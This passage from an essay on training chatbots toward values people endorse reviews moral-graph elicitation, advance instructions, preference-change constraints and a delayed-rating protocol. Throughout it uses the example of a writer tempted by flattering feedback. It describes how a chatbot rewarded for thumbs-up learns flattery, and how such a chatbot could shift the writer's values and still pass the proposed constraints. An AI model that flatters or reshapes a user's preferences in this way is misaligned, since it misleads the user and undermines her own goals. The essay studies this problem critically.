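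In their method, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework. It asks what an AI system should consider when replying. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, or when the participant has lived by it. It then summarises the value on a card, which the participant can edit.

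Next, GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants judge whether that person became wiser. The new value is wiser in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with further concerns. When most participants agree that a change was wise, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

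The writer might contribute a card about reassurance that keeps her writing and another about hearing the truth. Suppose most people judge that someone becomes wiser by moving from reassurance to truth, and also by moving from truth to a third value, truth she can bear to use. The ranking method, PageRank, counts chains of these judgments, so the third value can come out on top even if few people started with it. A chatbot that followed it would probably give her answer C, which praises the opening and then mentions the flaw. The method therefore favours a value that reconciles her desires, if there is one, and she doesn't have to disown either of them.

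Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant answered one of three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value's final position was fair. On abortion, the value that women with relevant experience most often expressed rose towards the top as more people took part, although those women had no extra votes.

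The method assumes that people can recognise a wiser value even if they have never lived by it. The high level of agreement fits this assumption, but the stories could also have produced it. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One check would be to tell each story in reverse. If participants thought one man had become wiser by moving from kindness to candour, and thought the same of another who made the opposite change, they would be judging the storytelling rather than the values.

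Agreement may also reflect a shared upbringing. The second writer's classmates might all agree that someone who learns to do without praise has become wiser. The graph also ranks values for a whole population. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later account of the method, describes the aim as identifying the wisest values of a collective. A developer could use the graph to decide how chatbots should generally treat nervous writers, but not to find out what this writer wants. Klingefjord and colleagues suggested several ways to train a chatbot on the graph but had not tested any when they published.

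### Instructions given in advance

The writer could also decide in advance which of her preferences counts. On Sunday she might tell the chatbot to name the main flaw in every draft, even if she later begs for compliments. A developer wouldn't have to infer anything from her clicks, and her Sunday preference would override her later ones.

Apps that limit screen time have long used such rules, but it is difficult to set the right strictness because people click past weak limits and abandon strict ones. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of a tool called HabitLab, whose users tended to start with difficult restrictions and drift towards easier ones, while still expecting to return to the difficult ones.

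Lukoff and colleagues tested a compromise with 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Each spent a week with an app that opened on recommended videos, a week with one that opened on a search box and a week with one that let them switch between the two. Being able to switch generally gave them a greater sense of control and more satisfaction, and they could still focus on their goals. So a limit may still help even if people can lift it. But a week may be too short for the drift seen in HabitLab to appear.

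In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) built an AI assistant that helps people stick to their stated plans. The user types what she intends to do and answers a couple of clarifying questions. The assistant then checks her screen every two seconds and sends a gentle reminder if she strays. If she has planned to relax with YouTube, it treats her work messages as the distraction, rather than assuming that work is better than rest.

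Over three weeks, 22 people tried this assistant, as well as a simpler reminder that only displayed their intention and a program that only recorded their activity. They were off task about 10% of the time with the assistant and 17% with the reminder. They also rated their activity as closer to their intentions with the assistant (4.44 out of five) than with the reminder (4.23). The difference in ratings is small, and some of the difference in time off task may reflect what language models classify as a distraction, because one was used to estimate it. Participants found the assistant more disruptive than the reminder. One asked why he had to keep answering the same questions, and another switched it off when making payments.

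Two recent studies of personal goals suggest that who writes an instruction matters more than how it is worded. In a preregistered experiment with 470 people, *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that goals written by a language model were better by the usual standards, such as being specific and measurable. But people who wrote their own goals felt more committed to them and were far more likely to have acted on them two weeks later. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) similarly reports lower commitment among people who used more elaborate chatbots. So the chatbot should probably ask questions and let the person write the instruction herself.

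Good questions would help her think of cases she might otherwise miss, such as what to do on the day of a rejection. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an interview that makes people consider what they want from a social media feed before software builds it. The effort puts some people off, though. In a trial of *Bonsai* (2025), a system that builds feeds from users' written goals, some of the 15 Bluesky users struggled with the mental work.

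She also needs rules for changing her mind. The earlier example of present bias suggests letting her cancel the instruction at any time, but having the cancellation take effect the next day. In that example, she valued praise at 5 and criticism at 4 while reading, so she would cancel if it took effect immediately. A day ahead, when both were in the future and counted half, she valued them at 2.5 and 4, so she would keep the instruction if she had to wait.

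The delay wouldn't trap the second writer. Suppose each harsh comment costs her 6 units overall because it stops her from writing. From a day away, she compares 2.5 for encouragement with −3 for harshness, so she cancels. The delay therefore blocks a passing temptation but not a change of mind that lasts. A full set of rules for the writer might be:

- The instruction covers comments on her drafts and nothing else, and expires after a month unless she renews it.
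- A cancellation takes effect the next morning.
- If she says she can't face criticism tonight, the chatbot postpones its comments but doesn't replace them with flattery.
- If she stops writing for several weeks, the chatbot points this out and asks whether she still wants the same treatment.

These rules would fail if she could avoid them by opening another company's chatbot. They also don't help people who don't foresee their own weakness.

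The developers would have to change training too. If they rewarded the chatbot for every thumbs-up, it would learn to give in when she begged for praise. While her instruction is in force, they should treat a thumbs-up for flattery as evidence of what she enjoys, and reward the chatbot for following the instruction.

### Constraining what training may do

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how an AI system may affect a person's preferences over time. It divides those preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The identity layer contains lasting commitments, including the higher-order desires that Frankfurt described. Within these limits, the system should promote its best estimate of the person's well-being.

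The coherence constraint limits how much conflict there may be between the layers:

J_coh = Σ γᵗ × D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

θₜ stands for all her preferences at time t, and sₜ for her situation and beliefs. D_coh measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do. The sum adds up this disagreement over the whole period, γ can give less weight to later conflict, and ε_coh is the most conflict that the constraint allows.

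The reflective-endorsement constraint concerns how she sees things at the end:

J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

τ is everything that has happened, and θ_T is her preferences at the final time T. D_refl is high if she looks back and thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

Neither constraint protects the writer from a chatbot that changes her standards. Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures of disagreement, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which (in bits) is 0 if two layers would always choose with the same probabilities and 1 if they would never make the same choice. Suppose her short-term wants would pick praise 90% of the time and her values would pick it 10% of the time. The divergence is then 0.53. Compare two chatbots over 60 evenings, without discounting:

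| | First 30 evenings | Last 30 evenings | Total conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid chatbot: her layers keep disagreeing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 31.9 |
| Flattering chatbot: her values give way after 30 evenings | 15.9 | 0 | 15.9 |

If the limit is 20, only the flattering chatbot is acceptable. It could also pass the endorsement test, because by the end she is glad of the flattery. Carroll and colleagues found this problem with judging a system by a person's final preferences.

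Kanwal and Tran propose three further constraints that could help. The first limits how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline. The second forbids behaviour that is expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate. The third requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The limit on influence would probably rule out the flattering chatbot, but it might also rule out a patient one that taught the second writer to accept encouragement. Kanwal and Tran recognise that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences are harmful, and suggest that an educational system, for instance, might use a human tutor as the baseline.

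Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and report no experiment. They leave open how to separate the layers, how to measure conflict and regret, and where to set the limits. These choices can decide the outcome. With a limit of 35 instead of 20, both chatbots above would satisfy the coherence constraint, and with a limit of 10, neither would. The system would also have to estimate what she values and what she would regret, so the constraints don't remove the need for better questions.

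### A protocol for the writer

A developer could combine an immediate rating, a question about endorsement and a delayed rating. Before the writer chooses, the website tells her that the draft has the flaw B describes, so that ignorance can't explain her choice. After she picks A or B, the website asks, "Are you glad to have chosen for the reason you did?" Two days later, it shows her both answers again without reminding her which she chose, and asks her to pick one and say whether she has learned anything relevant since.

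Suppose 100 writers do this. The numbers are invented:

| Glad of her reason? | Choice two days later | Picked A first | Picked B first | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The same | 30 | 24 | Trains on the choice |
| No | The other answer | 20 | 2 | Trains on the later choice |
| Yes | The other answer | 10 | 2 | Trains on the later choice if she learned something relevant, and otherwise asks again |
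| No | The same | 10 | 2 | Trains on neither, and offers her an advance instruction |

These rules override her click without new information only when both of her other answers go against it. The writers in the second row are like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because they disown the desire that moved them and choose differently once it has weakened. Those in the third row may have changed their minds or learned something. In the fourth row, the temptation may have lasted two days, or the writer may have said she wasn't glad because that answer sounded more serious. If she accepts an instruction that removes the flattery, she probably meant what she said.

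The immediate clicks favour A by 70 to 30, a gap of 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Under the protocol, the first two rows alone give 32 votes for A and 44 for B, which puts B ahead by 0.32. The developer should keep both results. One reward model could predict what people will enjoy and another what they will endorse. A wide gap between their predictions would suggest a conflict, and the developer could train for answers that do well on both, as C might.

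The combined result would suit thirty of the writers badly, because they were happy to choose praise and stayed happy. B should therefore be at most a default that they can change. If the second writer clicked on A, she would say she wasn't glad, pick B two days later and end up in the second row. The developer would then train on the preference that stops her from writing. To catch this, the website could ask her a month later whether she is still working on the book.

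The endorsement question might change the later choice. Someone who has just said she regrets choosing A may feel she ought to avoid A next time to be consistent. The developer could measure this effect by leaving the question out for a random group.

### Burden, privacy and missing answers

Each method asks something different of people:

| Method | Effort | Private information | Who may be missing |
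|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about ideals | Seconds per answer | What people dislike about their own tastes | People in a hurry |
| Delayed ratings | A second visit | Conversations stored for days | People who don't come back |
| Simulated hindsight | None, if a model does the rating | Little | People whose aims the simulation misses |
| Moral graph | About 15 minutes | Personal stories | People without time for an interview |
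| Advance instructions | Some thought, then renewals | Known weaknesses | People who don't foresee temptation |
| Constraints on training | Little directly | A continuing record of preferences and beliefs | People the system rarely sees |

Missing answers can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. Suppose 60% of the writers who have changed their minds return after two days, because they are keen to say so, but only 30% of the others do. In the first two rows of the protocol, the developer would then expect about 10 votes for A and 19 for B. The gap in B's favour would double from 0.32 to 0.63, although the writers' preferences would be the same. Paying a random sample of writers to return would help more than collecting many more clicks from volunteers.

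The experience of Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggests that follow-up ratings will often be missing. Their browser extension obtained one for 39% of the conversations it recorded. Users did not necessarily decline the rest, because the extension asked for a second rating only when it later detected related activity in their browsing or email. To reduce the privacy risk, it sensibly kept browsing records on the user's own computer, showed the user which period would be shared, and uploaded the records only if the user agreed.

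The writer's protocol would need at least that. Anyone who saw a record that she picked A would learn little about her, but someone who wanted to manipulate her could use a record that she craves praise and is ashamed of it. The developer could calculate the result on her device and collect only which answer to train on, not her reasons. This would protect her better, but if the rules went wrong, it would be harder to find out why.

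She may not answer honestly, even in private, because saying she wishes she wanted criticism is more flattering than admitting she is content with compliments. One remedy is to give her answer a consequence, by telling her that if she says she wishes she had wanted the criticism, the chatbot will be blunt about her next three drafts. A writer who was only trying to sound serious would then have a reason to admit that she likes the praise. But some writers who do want to change would also turn down the blunt feedback, because the first of those drafts might be due tonight.
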